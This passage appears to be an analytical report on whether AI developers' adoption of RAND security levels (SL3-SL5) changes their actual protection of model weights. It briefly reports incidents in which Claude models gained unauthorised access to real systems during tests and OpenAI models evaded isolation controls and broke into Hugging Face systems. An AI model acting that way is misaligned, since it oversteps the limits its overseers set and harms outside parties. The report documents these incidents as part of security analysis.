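The SL4 recommendation appeared in February 2026 with a new public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The table combines the current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026, updated October 19) with the completed and revised goals in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Security goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Done, with two projects |
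| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, and estimate its cost | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Broadly done, with working prototypes but little attention to physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced a model's output | September 30, 2026 | Done, and running on live systems |
| Record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
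| Complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open, with data centres and platforms added |

The secure research environment is the clearest example of work that could help against states. Anthropic postponed it in May to concentrate on the long list of ordinary improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had changed more than its wording. It had built environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, had begun to introduce some of the necessary controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

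The verification project addresses a different danger, that an intruder might secretly alter or replace a model. Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. So far the signatures have detected one harmless glitch.

Anthropic's choice of projects leaves a gap around insiders with access, whom ASL-3 also leaves out. Of the seven candidates it suggested in February, Anthropic chose only the secure environment, and it added the verification project. It passed over two pilots aimed at these insiders. One would have staff work with models only through software interfaces, never with the raw weights, which closely resembles a measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark. The other would continuously vet people in high-risk roles. Anthropic may be working on both outside the roadmap.

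It is hard to know how much of this work the SL4 label explains. In its policy, Anthropic calls its industry recommendations the "north star" for planning its own protections, so the two are probably connected. But Anthropic doesn't mention RAND's levels when it summarises the goals, and some of the goals have other causes. Anthropic added data centres to its list because it is building more of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

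The main protections Anthropic has disclosed for its model weights have hardly changed. Its February 2026 risk report listed ten notable controls, and the blogger's summary of the August report also lists ten. At least nine are the same, and most of them were already in the ASL-3 report of May 2025, nine months before Anthropic first recommended SL4. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the controls may have improved or fallen short in ways outsiders can't see.

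Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the July 1, 2027 deadline for its largest security goal. It recommends SL4 for models with that ability. It expects to have achieved most of its security goals by the time its models can do this, but that expectation is not a promise to reach SL4.

### Google's Level 2+

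In April 2026 Google raised its recommended security level from SL2 to its new Level 2+ for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Whether this required new work depends on the security Google already had in place.

Besides insider-risk teams and checks on staff, Google's example measures for Level 2+ include handling untrusted data in sealed-off environments, simulated attacks by well-resourced groups, and specialists who look for intruders before an alarm goes off. But Google writes that the measures "may include" these, so it isn't committed to any one of them.

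Level 2+ probably describes mostly security that Google already had. Its examples include background checks, which the same framework elsewhere lists as a baseline control that already protects against employees misusing Google's models. Another example is round-the-clock incident response, which a company running one of the world's largest computer networks probably had before April. Google also says that its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

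Google's reasons for not going further are more informative. At four of its five thresholds, it weighs security against the potential harm to innovation. The full automation of AI research is the only threshold where it accepts that the right level of security may be very costly.

Google appears to believe that the higher levels would require real sacrifices, since its staff would have had little reason to avoid SL3 and invent Level 2+ if the numbers were only words to them. This is some evidence that Google takes the scale seriously, but it also suggests that a company can do so without spending more, by working out what each level would cost and recommending one it can accept. Google could instead have avoided SL3 because it feared that a court or a critic would hold it to that level.

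Google's recommended levels may also have limited influence on decisions inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It advised the company to make its thresholds measurable and to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". ASL-3 influenced Anthropic's priorities partly because a model's release could depend on it. Google's levels would have the same effect only if someone were able and willing to withhold a model.

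### Companies that do not cite the levels

There is little sign that companies without RAND's vocabulary have weaker security. If the vocabulary leads to spending, they should, other things being equal. OpenAI doesn't publish a security budget either, but outside reviewers have rated it about the same as Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The two companies also tied there for their descriptions of security measures, and Amazon, which doesn't cite RAND, scored higher than both.

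During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. It cites the incident as a reason for stronger security standards across the industry. Anthropic has also reported incidents, so OpenAI's incident doesn't show that companies using RAND's terms are safer.

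In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments about AI, and Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what each company had published by December 31, 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised.

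Three of the questions concerned weights, covering whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to relevant staff. Companies averaged 17% on these questions, compared with 53% across all the commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weights, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

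A company scored zero when Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, which could happen even if its security was good. The companies had not promised to publish any evidence, and some had good reason to keep quiet about their defences. Others mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard weights suited them badly. The study therefore measures how little the public could verify roughly 17 months after the first companies signed.

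Eight of the companies also appear in METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks. The three of those eight that now cite RAND (Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) all scored above zero. So did Amazon and OpenAI, which don't cite it, while Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA scored zero. It looks as if companies that already had security measures to report were more likely to cite RAND, which would make the citation a result of good security rather than a cause. But with so few companies, all three would be among the five non-zero scorers about 18% of the time by chance.

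Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, and especially that they clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. This information is needed to distinguish substantive from rhetorical adoption, and nobody has provided it for RAND's levels.

### Where developers stand on the scale

As of early December 2026, no outside assessor appears to have published a full assessment of a named developer against one of RAND's levels. The public evidence is second-hand, chiefly accounts by Faisal and Mehta of the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on an AI security blog, puts frontier companies in general at broadly SL3.

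None of these accounts makes clear whether "SL3" refers to RAND's goal or its list of measures. If a company stops nearly every criminal group but lacks many of the measures, an assessor who works from the list will give it a lower rating than one who works from the goal.

Anthropic's description of its own security is roughly consistent with the outside estimates, since ASL-3 leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of software flaws.

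Commercial self-interest would produce much the same result. A developer loses money if a criminal gang sells its model or a competitor copies it, so it has a financial reason to guard against both. Protection against a foreign intelligence agency costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the public. Companies acting in their own interest might well end up near SL3, whether or not their policies mention RAND. They might also all be near SL3 because nobody has found a way to go much further while serving millions of customers over the internet.

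The ratings also fit the coordination explanation, since developers can share a focal point and still not trust one another enough to pay for SL4. But they are evidence against any simple claim that citing a higher level makes a company more secure.

### An attempt to turn SL5 into controls

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, concrete enough to build. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents the first draft of its requirements, which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

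The draft supplements NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, so it includes only what a company would have to add or change. A security team that already uses the catalogue could turn the draft into a budget request, which would be much harder to do with the phrase "SL5" alone.

Under the draft, a developer would work on its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would stay in separate enclaves that run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave would have to fit within one facility. Its outgoing connection would be so slow that larger transfers would have to be carried on encrypted physical media. This might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

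The buildings would follow parts of the American standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with radio shielding and entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. The AI chips would need to prevent their host computers from accessing their memory. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs don't guard against physical attacks. A new chip takes years to develop, so an AI developer has to ask for such features long before it needs them.

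The task force is good evidence that RAND's label can mobilise people. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, whose employers give up some of their working time. The people it thanks include four from Anthropic and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. OpenAI leaves RAND's levels out of its governance framework, yet its head of security contributed to a standard named after one of them. The vocabulary has evidently spread further among security staff than the companies' policies would suggest, which fits the explanation based on shared professions. According to the draft, the people thanked don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

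The draft doesn't solve the problem of verification. Although an outside auditor could check many of the controls, the draft has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit a secure facility. The company also decides which of its models need SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company may be unable to vet its employees thoroughly enough without the government's help. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against attacks by states, or reliably detect malicious material in training data. No developer appears to have committed to the draft, and one that followed it in full still couldn't be sure of stopping a top-priority state operation.

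### Whether spending follows words

Supporters of voluntary policies can reply that the words normally come first. Once a company has published a standard, its security staff can cite it when they ask for money, and critics can point out where the company falls short. When Karnofsky helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, he expected companies to work hard to avoid that embarrassment, even if their commitments weren't ironclad. Anthropic similarly says it hopes its roadmap will act as a "forcing function" on its many departments. All its full-time employees can read the unredacted version.

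ASL-3 suggests that this can work. But a company that falls short of a standard can also change the standard. It will do the security work only if both of these are true:

*cost of closing the gap < cost of leaving it open*

*cost of closing the gap < cost of changing the promise*

Suppose that closing a gap would cost $20 million and leaving it open would cost $30 million in lost business. The company should close it. If it could rewrite its policy and suffer only $5 million worth of criticism, however, it would do better to rewrite. (The figures are invented.)

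In 2025 Anthropic both built the bandwidth limits and, in the same month, narrowed its promise about insiders. In 2026 it stopped promising to act alone to protect its weights against states. Karnofsky recalls that the urgency behind ASL-3 had disappeared by then. The next goals seemed "daunting and abstract", and staff could either pursue long shots or improve security gradually. A published standard seems to help most when the company can see how to meet it. SL4 may be too far beyond current security for Anthropic to see how, and the smaller projects on the roadmap are probably a better incentive.

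Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic calls the items on its roadmap public goals rather than commitments, and it judges for itself whether its arguments for safety are good enough. Mowshowitz describes the text fairly, but the goals may still affect behaviour, since Anthropic finished several of them roughly on time, after postponing one.

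Critics can also use RAND's scale without a company's permission, and reviewers have already rated OpenAI on it, so a developer that cites the levels gives outsiders little new. Citing them may have more effect on employees, because a security chief can hold executives to a level the company has named.

Google adopted RAND's levels outright less than two years ago, and Anthropic began recommending SL4 less than one year ago. Buildings and chips for the higher levels take longer than that to build, so the lack of visible results doesn't prove that developers will never pay for them. By July 2027, Anthropic should be able to report whether it has completed most of its security improvements, although it grades its own progress. It also plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to AI companies. With that access, evaluators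 could check a claimed security level from the inside.
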